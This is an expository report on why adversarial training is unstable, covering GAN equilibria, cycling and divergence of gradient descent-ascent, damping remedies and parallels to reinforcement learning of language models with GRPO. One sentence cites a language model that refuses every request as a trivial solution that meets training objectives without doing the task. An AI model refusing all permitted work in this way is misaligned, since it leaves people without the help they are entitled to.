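# Why adversarial training is hard to control: divergence and collapse in GANs, and what carries over to language models

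## The adversarial game and its intended end point

Adversarial training is a family of machine-learning methods in which two or more models learn at the same time and each model's objective depends on what the others do. The best-studied case is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) as a way to produce new data, such as images, that resemble a training set. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random noise into samples, and the discriminator estimates the probability that each sample it receives, real or generated, is real. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, and says that competition should improve both until nobody can tell the counterfeits from real money.

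Researchers have since put language models into similar arrangements, where one model writes and another judges, or one sets problems and another solves them. How far these arrangements share the problems of GANs is partly an empirical question. This report explains the original game first because several of its failures are visible in the algebra.

### The value function and the training loop

Write z for a draw of random noise, G(z) for the sample the generator makes from it, and D(x) for the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is real. One number, the value function, scores both players:

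V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is an average, over real data in the first term and over noise in the second, and the logarithms are natural. The first term is high when the discriminator gives real samples probabilities near 1, and the second is high when it gives generated samples probabilities near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator's parameters to raise V and the generator's to lower it. The game is therefore zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss.

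Goodfellow and colleagues trained the two networks in alternation. One round goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of noise, turn it into samples with the generator, and draw a batch of the same size from the real data.
2. Compute V on the two batches and move the discriminator's parameters a small step in the direction that raises it, leaving the generator alone. Do this k times, with fresh batches each time. (They used k = 1, the cheapest choice.)
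3. Draw new noise, generate samples, and pass them through the discriminator. Trace the gradient of V back through the discriminator into the generator, and move the generator's parameters a small step in the direction that lowers V, leaving the discriminator alone.
4. Start again.

Some practitioners update both networks at once instead. Both schedules are forms of gradient descent-ascent, and Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) analysed both in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* Most implementations also replace the generator's term in V with a "non-saturating" loss, which gives a stronger gradient early in training.

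Step 3 uses no real data. The generator learns about the training set only through the discriminator. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, counted this as an advantage because the generator cannot copy training examples directly. It also means that the generator can only be as good as the discriminator's feedback allows.

### What the best discriminator computes

Suppose the generator stands still for a while. Let p_data(x) be the probability of x in the real data and p_g(x) its probability under the generator. Each possible x then contributes to V the amount

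p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x))

and a discriminator flexible enough to take any value at any point can maximise these contributions one at a time. An expression of the form a log y + b log(1 − y) has slope a/y − b/(1 − y), which is zero at y = a/(a + b). So the best response to a fixed generator is

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

The discriminator's output is above one half where real samples are more common than generated ones, and below one half where they are less common.

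Now put this discriminator back into V, and let m be the even mixture of the two distributions, (p_data + p_g)/2. Each of the two terms becomes −log 2 plus a Kullback–Leibler (KL) term, where KL(p‖m) is the average of log(p/m) over samples from p. The result is

V = −log 4 + 2 · JS(p_data, p_g)

with JS = ½ KL(p_data‖m) + ½ KL(p_g‖m). JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, log 2 or about 0.69, when they do not overlap at all. (Most authors call it a divergence, and *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) keeps the word "distance" for its square root; the figures below are without the root.) Against a perfect discriminator, then, a generator that lowers V is reducing its distance from the data. The lowest value it can reach is −log 4, about −1.386, and it gets there only by reproducing the data distribution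 exactly, at which point the best discriminator's output is ½ everywhere.

In an example with two possible outcomes, A and B, the data contain A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, while the generator produces them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The best discriminator outputs 0.8/1.2 = 0.67 on A and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 on B. The mixture m is (0.6, 0.4), the two KL terms are 0.092 and 0.081, and the distance is their average, about 0.086 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). V is −1.214. The generator produces too little A, and the discriminator's higher score on A pushes it to produce more.

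The intended end point is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing only its own behaviour. In the example, this puts the generator at (0.8, 0.2) and the discriminator at ½ on both outcomes. Any change to the discriminator alone lowers V and so leaves it worse off. But with the discriminator at ½ everywhere, V is −log 4 whatever the generator produces, so changing the generator alone has no immediate effect on V. The change leaves the generator worse off only once the discriminator responds.

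Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training converges to this end point if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every round and the updates act directly on the distribution p_g, in small enough steps. Real training instead updates the parameters of a neural network, which removes the convexity that the proof relies on. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) showed that an equilibrium exists whenever the generator can match the data exactly, but may not exist otherwise. In the paper's counterexample, the data follow a bell curve wider than the noise, and a constraint on the generator's weights stops it from stretching the noise far enough.

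### Why neither loss curve measures progress

In ordinary training, a model minimizes a single, fixed loss function, so a lower loss means a better model, at least on the training data. In a GAN, each network's loss also depends on the other network's parameters, so every update to one changes the loss function that the other is minimizing. Goodfellow noted that a step that lowers one network's loss may raise the other's, and that the two can keep undoing each other's progress indefinitely.

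The two-outcome game shows how badly this can mislead. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) points out that, in games over a finite set of outcomes, the value function is linear in the generator's probabilities when the discriminator is fixed. A linear function has its minimum at a corner, so the generator's best response is to put all its probability on the outcome with the highest score, here A. If each player in turn makes its full best response, the game runs as follows.

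| Generator's probabilities (A, B) | Best discriminator (A, B) | Distance from the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.67, 0.25 | 0.086 |
| 1, 0 | 0.44, 1 | 0.075 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0.17 | 0.423 |
| 1, 0 | 0.44, 1 | 0.075 |

The last two generators then alternate forever. Measured against the old discriminator, the first move lowers V from −1.21 to −1.70, well below the supposed minimum of −1.386. Once the discriminator adapts, V rises to −1.24, so almost all of the apparent gain came from measuring against an out-of-date discriminator. Actual training takes small steps rather than full best responses, so the table exaggerates the effect, but the same error is present in any generator loss.

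It shows up in real image models too. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) uses the discriminator's objective to estimate the Jensen–Shannon distance during standard GAN training. With a convolutional generator, the pictures got better while the estimate rose or stayed flat, often close to its maximum of 0.69. Farnia and Ozdaglar trained three kinds of GAN on two image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of faces, for 200,000 generator steps. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for 10,000 more steps. At a Nash equilibrium, the generator should have been unable to improve its objective. In all six runs the objective fell quickly, which would normally suggest progress, but the pictures were ruined.

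*A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs* (Grnarova, Levy and colleagues, 2018) proposes a better measure, the duality gap, though it takes extra computation. The gap is the value of the objective after training a fresh worst-case discriminator against the current generator, minus its value after training a fresh worst-case generator against the current discriminator. It is zero at an equilibrium and, for networks of unlimited capacity, never smaller than the Jensen–Shannon distance. For the opening pair in the table it is 0.24, using the paper's objective, which is half of V. On toy data made of 8, 20 or 25 clusters, the gap went to zero in runs that converged and swung widely in runs that did not. In a GAN that had settled on producing a single class of handwritten digit, the gap was flat but stayed above zero. The two worst cases can't be computed exactly, so in practice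 they come from a limited number of further training steps, and an opponent trained too briefly makes the gap look smaller than it is.

This set-up leads to three kinds of failure, which roughly match those listed in Google's guide for developers: failure to converge, vanishing gradients and mode collapse. Each update moves the other player's target, so the pair may circle the equilibrium or move away from it. The generator learns only through the discriminator, so a discriminator that separates real from fake too easily can leave it with almost no learning signal. Mode collapse, a loss of variety in the generator's output, may occur because the best response to any fixed discriminator is to produce whatever scores highest. With other objectives, the system can settle on a trivial solution that satisfies the objectives without doing the intended task. For example, a language model that refuses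 every request is very hard to trick into a harmful answer.

### The same game with language models

A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. Here the situation is the prompt and the action is the answer. The reward is a number that scores the answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes two main sources of reward in current practice: models trained to predict human preferences, and automatic checks on tasks with verifiable answers.

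Goodfellow called the GAN generator's situation "a strange kind of reinforcement learning". It is unusual in two ways. The reward changes as the discriminator learns, and the generator receives the reward's gradient as well as its value. A language model trained against a judge that is itself learning also faces a changing reward, but it usually receives no gradient from the judge, because gradients can't pass back through a discrete choice of words. If the reward comes from a fixed program, such as a test suite, neither difference applies, and training is ordinary optimisation with a lot of noise.

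Without that gradient, the standard approach is the policy gradient. The model produces some answers, each answer receives a reward r, and the update raises the log-probability of each answer in proportion to its reward. The gradient of the expected reward is E[r · ∇ log π(answer | prompt)], where π is the policy. Subtracting a baseline from r, typically an estimate of the expected reward for that prompt, makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older of the two main methods, trains a separate network to supply the baseline.

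*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, that does without this network, which according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is typically as large as the policy itself. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each one relative to the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one answer out of four is correct and gets a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, the correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely, and a clipping rule limits how much any single change in probability can add to the objective. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If the judge raises every answer's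 score by the same amount, the update stays the same, because it depends only on differences within the group. A rising average reward may therefore reflect a better policy or a more lenient judge, much as a GAN's loss depends on the state of both players.

The remaining term in the objective is the KL penalty, which subtracts β times KL(π‖π_ref). This divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers, where π_ref is a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) lists the penalty's purposes as steadier updates, less drift from the starting model and the preservation of general abilities. The GAN value function has no corresponding term. However, the penalty does fairly little to preserve variety. If a policy stops producing answers that held half of the reference model's probability and doubles the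 probability of the rest, it incurs a penalty of only β log 2, or about 0.69β, and β is often a few hundredths or less.

Practice varies on whether to use the penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves it out when training models to solve mathematics problems with tools, with rewards from a rule-based checker. In the experiments of *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without the penalty collapsed when the reward was sparse and came only at the end, and the error rate rose over training. Those models were trained from scratch, so there was no earlier model to stay close to, and the penalty instead kept the policy near the version that had produced the latest batch of answers. The result therefore supports using the penalty to limit abrupt updates, but is weaker evidence for using it to keep a policy close to a model that already behaves well.

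## Why the two players circle the solution or move away from it

The smallest GAN that fails to converge has two parameters, one for each player. Mescheder and colleagues call it the Dirac-GAN, after the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on a single point. Every real sample is 0, and every generated sample is θ, the generator's parameter. The discriminator gives a sample x the score ψx, a straight line through the origin whose slope, ψ, is the discriminator's parameter. A high score means "generated" here, the reverse of Goodfellow's convention.

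The generator is trained to lower the value function L(θ, ψ) = f(θψ) + f(0), and the discriminator is trained to raise it. Choosing f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)) gives the original GAN. Choosing f(t) = t gives L = θψ. This is the Wasserstein GAN, which is based on a different distance between distributions, but without its limit on the discriminator's slope. In both cases the only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0, where the generator matches the data and the discriminator gives every input the same score. Mescheder and colleagues point out that linear discriminators are as powerful as arbitrary ones on these data, so the behavior described below does not result from using a straight line.

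### Why the slope peaks as the generator arrives

In the linear game with very small steps, θ changes at the rate −ψ and ψ at the rate θ. Suppose the generator θ starts at 1 and the slope ψ at 0. While θ is positive, a steeper line separates generated from real samples better, so the slope rises and pushes the generator down towards 0. The slope peaks when θ reaches 0. Because the generator's speed equals the slope, the generator is moving fastest as it passes its target. The slope then falls but stays positive until θ reaches −1, so it keeps pushing the generator away from 0. Then the same sequence runs in the other direction.

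The game does not return the slope to zero by the time the generator reaches the data. When θ = 0, real and generated samples coincide, so every slope scores equally well and the discriminator has no gradient. Even a generator that starts exactly on the data will leave it unless the slope is also zero.

The sum θ² + ψ² changes at the rate 2θ(−ψ) + 2ψθ, which is zero. The pair therefore circles the solution at a constant distance, much as a weight on a frictionless spring oscillates forever. The same cancellation occurs with the original GAN's f.

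### What finite steps do

Real training takes steps of some size h. If both players move at once, the new values are θ − hψ and ψ + hθ, and

(θ − hψ)² + (ψ + hθ)² = (1 + h²)(θ² + ψ²)

Each step follows the tangent to the circle and so ends slightly outside it. With h = 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by a factor of √1.01, or about 0.5%, per step. A lap takes about 63 steps and ends 37% further out, and after 1,000 steps the pair is about 145 times as far away as it started. Cutting the step size to 0.01 slows the growth but doesn't stop it. The same number of laps then takes 10,000 steps, over which the distance grows by 65%.

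The general tool for analyzing this behavior is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how each parameter's rate of change responds to a small change in every parameter. If an eigenvalue at an equilibrium has a negative real part, a small deviation shrinks; if the real part is positive, the deviation grows. The imaginary part gives the speed of rotation. When both players update simultaneously with step size h, each eigenvalue μ becomes a multiplier 1 + hμ on the deviation, which shrinks to zero only if every multiplier has an absolute value below 1. For the Dirac-GAN, the eigenvalues ±f′(0)i have no real part, so the multipliers exceed 1 in absolute value for every step size. The original GAN's loss has f′(0) = ½, which only slows the growth near the solution, to about 3.5-fold in 1,000 steps.

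Alternating updates do a little better. If the generator moves first and the discriminator responds to its new position, the multipliers have an absolute value of 1. In the linear game, θ² + ψ² − hθψ then stays constant, and the pair moves around a slightly flattened circle. Extra discriminator updates do not stop the cycling. At h = 0.1, the path stays bounded with up to 399 discriminator updates per generator update, and beyond 400 it moves outwards.

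The same behaviour occurs with real images. *Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems* (Grimmer, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes a very simple GAN for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The discriminator was a logistic function of a weighted sum of pixel values, and the generator shifted random noise by a learned amount. With a single starting point and step size (0.2), simultaneous updates spiralled outwards, alternating updates fell into a stable cycle, and the extragradient method, which takes its gradient one step ahead, converged. Results from single-layer networks are weak evidence about large GANs, but the experiment rules out the one-number data set as the cause.

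### The missing damping

Many GANs do settle, however, and Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, proved that under certain conditions they should. Their proof replaces the noisy updates with a smooth flow and examines its Jacobian at an equilibrium. With the discriminator's parameters listed first, the matrix has four blocks:

| | Discriminator | Generator |
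|---|---|---|
| **Discriminator** | 2f″(0)·K_DD | f′(0)·K_DG |
| **Generator** | −f′(0)·K_DGᵀ | 0 |

K_DD measures how strongly the discriminator's scores on real data respond to its own parameters. K_DG measures how strongly a change in the generator alters the discriminator's gradient. The generator's own block is zero because all generators do equally well against a discriminator that gives every sample the same score, so the generator has no damping of its own. The discriminator is damped if f curves downwards at zero (f″(0) < 0) and K_DD is positive.

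The key lemma is that damping only the discriminator is enough for local convergence. The two off-diagonal blocks have opposite signs, so they rotate the generator's motion into the discriminator, where it is damped. Motion could go undamped only if the discriminator stayed entirely still, which is impossible if every change in the generator changes the discriminator's gradient. All the eigenvalues then have negative real parts, and training that starts close enough to the equilibrium converges exponentially. The proof sets aside the flat directions of the blocks, along which different parameter settings of a neural network compute the same function.

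The proof requires a generator that can match the data (or, in another version, a discriminator that is linear in its parameters). It also requires f″(0) < 0, which excludes the Wasserstein GAN, and Nagarajan and Kolter show that the Wasserstein GAN can cycle forever. The most demanding condition is that every generator close to the solution must have exactly the same support as the data, where a distribution's support is the set of samples it can produce.

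The Dirac-GAN violates this condition, since a generator at 0.01 never produces a 0. The score ψx changes with ψ in proportion to x, and x is 0 for every real sample, so K_DD is zero and the Jacobian has no damping term.

Images have much the same problem. Photographs fill only a thin sheet in the space of all possible pixel values, and a slightly wrong generator produces pictures slightly off the sheet. The real data don't constrain how the discriminator's score changes in that direction, so nothing flattens its slope there. Data with a little thickness formally satisfy the condition, but this helps little. If the real and generated samples of the Dirac-GAN are both normally distributed with standard deviation σ, training with the original loss and simultaneous updates converges only for steps below about 2σ². Reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 therefore lowers the limit from about 2 to about 0.02.

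### Putting the damping back

Instance noise artificially widens the two distributions by adding random noise to both real and generated samples. A steep discriminator then misjudges many noisy samples, so a gentler slope scores better on its objective. With noise of standard deviation σ, the real part of the eigenvalues is f″(0)σ². For the original GAN this is −σ²/4, so the two players converge. In the linear case f″ is zero, so the noise averages out of the gradient and the players spiral outwards as before.

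A zero-centred gradient penalty acts on the slope directly. Mescheder and colleagues propose two versions. R1 charges the discriminator γ/2 times the average squared gradient of its score with respect to the input, measured on real data, and R2 does the same on generated data. In the Dirac-GAN both come to γψ²/2. The slope now changes at the rate θ − γψ, and in the linear game the squared factor per simultaneous step becomes

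1 − hγ + h²

as long as γ is below 2. The h² is the old outward drift and hγ is the friction. With h = 0.1 and γ = 1 the factor is √0.91, or about 0.954, and 100 steps bring the pair to within about 1% of its starting distance. (This is an average over a lap, and individual steps can still lead outwards.) The penalty has to be larger than the step size to have any net effect.

Increasing the penalty weight γ helps only up to a point. At γ = 2 the rotation disappears and the per-step factor improves to 0.9. At γ = 10 the penalty restrains the discriminator so much that the generator gets only a faint signal. The slower of the two factors is then 0.99, so more than a third of the distance to the solution remains after 100 steps. Above about γ = 20, the penalty itself makes the updates overshoot.

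For general GANs, Mescheder and colleagues proved that either penalty gives local convergence even when the supports differ. They still assume that the generator can match the data, the discriminator can detect any deviation from it, and training starts nearby. In their tests on two-dimensional data, R1 and R2 did only slightly better than unpenalised training. The difference was much larger on images. Without a penalty, training on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and on faces of 1024 × 1024 pixels soon collapsed, whereas R1 kept it stable. The later image model R3GAN uses both penalties.

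In the experiments on photographs, Grimmer and colleagues studied damping by gradually raising a penalty on the squared parameters of both players. Simultaneous updates first stopped diverging and settled into a limit cycle, a loop that attracts nearby paths. The loop shrank as the penalty grew and closed to a point somewhere between strengths of 0.4 and 0.6, a transition called a Hopf bifurcation. If the penalty is slightly too weak, GAN training can therefore stay in a small, persistent cycle that looks like noise.

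### Descent and rotation

Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, showed how to separate damping from rotation in any game with smooth losses. They arrange the second derivatives of the players' losses in a matrix H and split it into a symmetric part, S = (H + Hᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, A = (H − Hᵀ)/2. If A is zero everywhere, the players are in effect all descending a single function, and ordinary gradient descent works. If S is zero everywhere, the motion conserves half the squared length of the combined gradient, as a mechanical system conserves energy. The linear Dirac-GAN is purely rotational in this sense and conserves ½(θ² + ψ²). A gradient penalty adds γ to the discriminator's entry in S.

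Most games combine rotation with ordinary descent, and the rotation limits the learning rate even where training can converge. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which one player chooses x to minimise ½x² + 10xy and the other chooses y to minimise ½y² − 10xy. Gradient descent converged very slowly with a learning rate of 0.01, diverged slowly at 0.032 and diverged fast at 0.1. It converges only if the learning rate is below 2/101, or about 0.02. Without the 10xy terms, the limit would be 2.

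Their remedy, symplectic gradient adjustment, adds a multiple of Aᵀξ to the gradient, where ξ is the combined gradient of all players. In the linear Dirac-GAN, the adjustment moves both players straight towards the solution. It requires roughly two additional backward passes per update. It can move the players towards an unstable equilibrium, so the method includes a test that reverses its sign where necessary. On data made of 16 clusters, a generator trained with simultaneous gradient descent first lost most of the clusters and later switched between them, while one trained with the adjusted updates recovered all 16.

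With the adjustment, a player may take a step that raises its own loss. Balduzzi and colleagues accept this because they want a stable end point and do not care about either player's loss for its own sake.

### The remedies on one example

For L = θψ, a step of 0.1 and a starting distance of 1, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Average factor per step | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
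| Simultaneous steps | 1.005 | 1.64 |
| Instance noise, linear loss | 1.005 | 1.64 |
| Unequal rates (generator 0.01, discriminator 0.1) | 1.0005 | 1.05 |
| Alternating steps | 1 | about 1 |
| Extragradient | 0.995 | 0.61 |
| Optimistic steps | 0.995 | 0.61 |
| Zero-centred gradient penalty, γ = 1 | 0.954 | about 0.01 |
| Symplectic adjustment, strength 1 | 0.906 | 0.00005 |

Extragradient and optimistic steps use the rotation itself to move the players inwards, without adding a damping term. On a circle, the direction of travel a little further along points slightly more inwards than the direction at the current point. The extragradient method takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and applies it from the original point, which requires two gradient computations per update. The optimistic method instead estimates the change in the gradient from the previous step. It moves along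 twice the current gradient minus the previous one, so it needs only one new gradient per update. Over 1,000 updates at h = 0.1, extragradient brings the pair about 145 times closer to the solution, while plain simultaneous steps move it away by almost exactly the same factor.

Liang and Stokes (2019) proved in *Interaction Matters* that optimistic steps and three related methods converge exponentially on bilinear games, the many-parameter version of θψ. In their analysis, interaction between the players slows plain descent-ascent if the game already has damping. But interaction is the only source of curvature in a game without damping, and these methods use it to converge.

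But the look-ahead has to suit the game. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Training GANs with predictive projection centripetal acceleration*, tried a version with a trial step of length 1 and a real step of 0.3. It converged on the simple product game but diverged on 3θ² + φ² + 4θφ, where θ minimises and φ maximises. Plain steps of 0.1 converged on this second game. Consensus optimisation, which penalises the squared gradients of both players, does as well as the symplectic adjustment on θψ. However, Balduzzi and colleagues give a case where it climbs to the maximum of a function that both players are minimising.

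Two-time-scale updates give the players different learning rates, usually so that the discriminator stays ahead of the generator. With rates a and b, the factor per simultaneous step on θψ is √(1 + ab), which is above 1 for any positive a and b. The convergence proof for this method assumes that the best discriminator changes continuously with the generator. The Dirac-GAN has no best discriminator unless θ = 0, because a steeper slope always scores higher. Unequal rates can help in other games, such as those where the objective is concave in the discriminator's parameters and those parameters have fixed bounds, but the guarantee there uses a weaker notion of convergence.

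WGAN-GP, a widely used form of the Wasserstein GAN, also has a gradient penalty, but it pulls the steepness of the discriminator towards a positive target, usually 1. At the solution of the Dirac-GAN, the slope should be 0. Near the solution, the penalty pushes the slope away from 0, by about 0.1 per update at h = 0.1 with a penalty strength of 1, and this push never fades. Mescheder and colleagues proved that WGAN-GP therefore does not converge here with a fixed number of discriminator updates per round. They add that keeping the discriminator fully optimal might restore convergence. They also note that WGAN-GP works well in many applications, so evidently a GAN can produce good samples without reaching the exact equilibrium.

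The non-saturating loss falls in between. With infinitely small steps, the players' distance from the solution shrinks like 1/√t, so getting ten times closer takes a hundred times as long. With simultaneous steps of any fixed size, the equilibrium is unstable again.

### Averages, last iterates and recent results

When alternating updates move the players around a closed loop, their average position over many laps is the solution, although they never come near it. Theorists therefore distinguish convergence of the average from convergence of the last iterate, meaning the parameters at which training stops. *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games* (2026) proves that the average converges under alternating updates, with an error of order 1/T after T steps. Such a guarantee is of little use for GANs, because averaging a network's parameters from different points in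 a cycle may not produce a sensible network.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has settled several questions about the last iterate, mostly for games that are convex in one player's parameters and concave in the other's. GANs fall outside this class. Nagarajan and Kolter showed that a GAN's objective can be concave in both players' parameters, even when both networks are linear and arbitrarily close to the equilibrium. The newer theorems therefore explain how the methods work, but they don't guarantee that a GAN will converge.

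The most surprising fix is to run some steps of plain gradient descent-ascent backwards. Shugart and Altschuler (2025) proved in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* that the method then converges without any other additions. On θψ, the generator takes a normal step while the discriminator takes a reversed one, and then they swap. The two moves nearly cancel, and their net effect is to multiply both parameters by 1 − h², where h is the step size. They also proved that on bilinear games no schedule can work unless it includes negative steps, treats the players differently and varies over time. This explains why alternating and two-time-scale updates both fail on these games.

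Their best schedule also converges faster than optimistic and extragradient steps. Those methods need a number of updates proportional to κ, the squared ratio of the strongest interaction between the players to the weakest. The schedule needs a number proportional to √κ, which is the best possible for methods that use only gradients. For general convex-concave games, however, Shugart and Altschuler prove convergence only for the best iterate of the run, which may not be the last.

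The last iterate can converge more slowly than the average of the iterates. For extragradient, *Characterizing Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) gives a rate of 1/√T after T steps for the last iterate and 1/T for the average, so halving the error takes four times as many steps for the last iterate and twice as many for the average. *Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method* (2026) quotes a rate of 1/T for both extragradient and optimistic methods. For extragradient, this is compatible with the 1/√T rate because it applies to the square of the gradient's length, so the rate for the length itself is 1/√T.

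The convergence of optimistic gradient steps is an old, partly forgotten result. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (Orabona, 2026) traces it to a 1980 proof by Popov, which requires a step size below 1/(3L), where L bounds how quickly the gradient can change. For θψ, the step size must be below one third. Orabona extends the guarantee to a method for players who choose probabilities, in which each update multiplies a probability by a factor that depends on its payoff. This was difficult to prove because the method can slow down merely because a probability is approaching zero. ChatGPT 5.5 helped find the argument that solved this problem. The theorem doesn't establish how fast the method converges, and earlier work had shown that convergence can be arbitrarily slow even in simple matrix games.

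Two papers from late 2026 prove linear convergence rates, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* proves this for games in which incentives run in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* proves it for a method that shifts probability towards actions that would have done better in the past and, unlike the optimistic gradient methods, has no step size to tune.

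## Training that settles on something other than a solution

The remedies in the previous section can make training settle, but not necessarily on a solution. In ordinary minimisation, gradient descent from a random start almost never ends at a maximum or a saddle point (a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others), so it very probably stops at a local minimum. Gradient descent-ascent can instead stop at a point that is locally the worst for one player, or settle into a loop that contains no stationary point (a point where both players' gradients are zero).

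### Nash points and leader-follower points

Let x be the minimiser's parameter and y the maximiser's. At a local Nash point, neither player can do better by slightly changing its own parameter. A stationary point is a local Nash point if the objective's curvature is positive in x (f_xx > 0) and negative in y (f_yy < 0).

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argue that this is the wrong target for a GAN. Nash's definition suits players who choose at the same time. A GAN's objective has an order: the generator comes first, and the best discriminator against it then determines its score. They therefore define a local minimax point, where the minimiser leads and the maximiser follows. The follower must be at a local maximum. In addition, suppose the leader moves by up to a small distance δ and the follower then finds its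 best reply within a radius h(δ), which shrinks to zero along with δ. The leader must end up no better off. The corresponding test at a stationary point is

f_yy < 0 and f_xx − f_xy²/f_yy > 0

where f_xy measures the interaction between the players. (With many parameters, all of these are matrices.) Since f_yy is negative, subtracting the last term adds to the leader's curvature, and the addition is the cost of the follower's reply. So the leader may sit at the top of its own hill, as long as the follower makes every step down unprofitable.

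Every local Nash point is a local minimax point, but the converse is false. For example, if one player chooses x to minimize sin(x + y) and the other then chooses y to maximize it, there is no Nash point. At each stationary point the function curves the same way in x as in y, so one player could do better by moving. The function's maxima are still minimax points, because whatever x the first player chooses, the second can choose a y that returns the function to its maximum.

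### The same eigenvalues at two different kinds of point

In the game f(x, y) = −x² + 4xy − 2y², one player chooses x to minimise f and the other chooses y to maximise it. The origin is not a Nash point, because with y held at 0, f is −x², which the minimiser can lower by moving x in either direction. But the origin is a minimax point. If the minimiser moves first, the maximiser's best reply to any x is y = x, which makes f equal to x², so the minimiser does best at x = 0.

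When x is held at 0, the objective f = 2x² + 4xy + y² reduces to y², so y = 0 minimises the function that y is meant to maximise. The origin is therefore neither a Nash point nor a minimax point.

Under gradient descent-ascent with very small steps and equal learning rates, the parameters change at these rates:

- For −x² + 4xy − 2y², x changes at 2x − 4y and y at 4x − 4y.
- For 2x² + 4xy + y², x changes at −4x − 4y and y at 4x + 2y.

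Both coefficient matrices have trace −2 and determinant 8, so the eigenvalues in both games solve λ² + 2λ + 8 = 0 and are −1 ± i√7. The real part is negative, so both pairs spiral into the origin at the same rate and frequency. In each game, one player's own slope drives it away from the origin, but the interaction transfers its motion to the other player, whose damping is stronger.

| | −x² + 4xy − 2y² | 2x² + 4xy + y² |
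|---|---|---|
| Curvature in x | −2 | 4 |
| Curvature in y | −4 | 2 |
| Eigenvalues | −1 ± i√7 | −1 ± i√7 |
| Origin | minimax, not Nash | neither |
| Origin attracts if y's learning rate is | above half of x's | below twice x's |

Descent-ascent on 2x² + 4xy + y² finds the solution to a different game, in which y chooses first. In that game, x would reply with x = −y, the objective would become −y², and y would do best at 0. The updates specify which player leads only when the learning rates are unequal, as the last row of the table shows. If the maximiser learns more than twice as fast as the minimiser, the false solution repels the players while the true one still attracts them.

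Jin and colleagues proved more generally that, as the ratio of the maximiser's learning rate to the minimiser's grows without limit, the stable points of descent-ascent become exactly the local minimax points, except in degenerate cases where the maximiser's curvature is zero in some direction. For any fixed ratio, some games have minimax points that repel the players, and some have stable points that are not solutions whichever player moves first. Two-time-scale updates can therefore help match stable points to local minimax points, although they do nothing for the pure rotation of θψ.

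The best choice for the player who moves first may not be a stationary point. Suppose the minimiser moves first in f = 0.2xy − cos y, with y limited to the range from −2π to 2π. Its best choice is x = 0, where the maximiser's best replies are y = π and y = −π. At y = π the minimiser's gradient is about 0.63, so a gradient step moves x off the solution to a negative value. The best reply is then close to y = −π, which raises the objective above its value at the solution, but a maximiser taking small steps from y = π cannot jump there.

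### Games that offer nowhere good to stop

Some games have no Nash equilibrium. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives the example of (x − y)², where each player chooses a number from 0 to 1. The minimiser does best by matching the maximiser's number, but the maximiser would then do better with any other number. The paper also proves that deciding whether a game has such an equilibrium, even approximately, is NP-hard.

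GANs can be games of this sort. Farnia and Ozdaglar proved this for the original GAN and several variants, using a linear generator and normally distributed data more spread out than the generator is allowed to produce. The reason is much the same as in −x² + 4xy − 2y². Real samples outnumber generated ones in both tails, so the best discriminator scores the tails highly. If the discriminator then stays fixed, the generator gains by shifting its whole output towards either tail. It stays centred only because the discriminator responds to such shifts. But an equilibrium can exist even when the generator can't match the data. In the Wasserstein versions Farnia and Ozdaglar studied, the best generator forms a Nash equilibrium if the data are less spread out than anything the generator can produce.

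Worse, training can converge to a loop. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, add a small term to the product game:

f = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4)

The squared distance from the origin now changes at the rate 2ε(y² − y⁴). Its average over a circle of radius r is positive when r² is below 4/3 and negative when r² is above it. The players therefore settle into a loop of radius about 1.15, whether they start inside or outside it. The only stationary point is the origin, which repels them.

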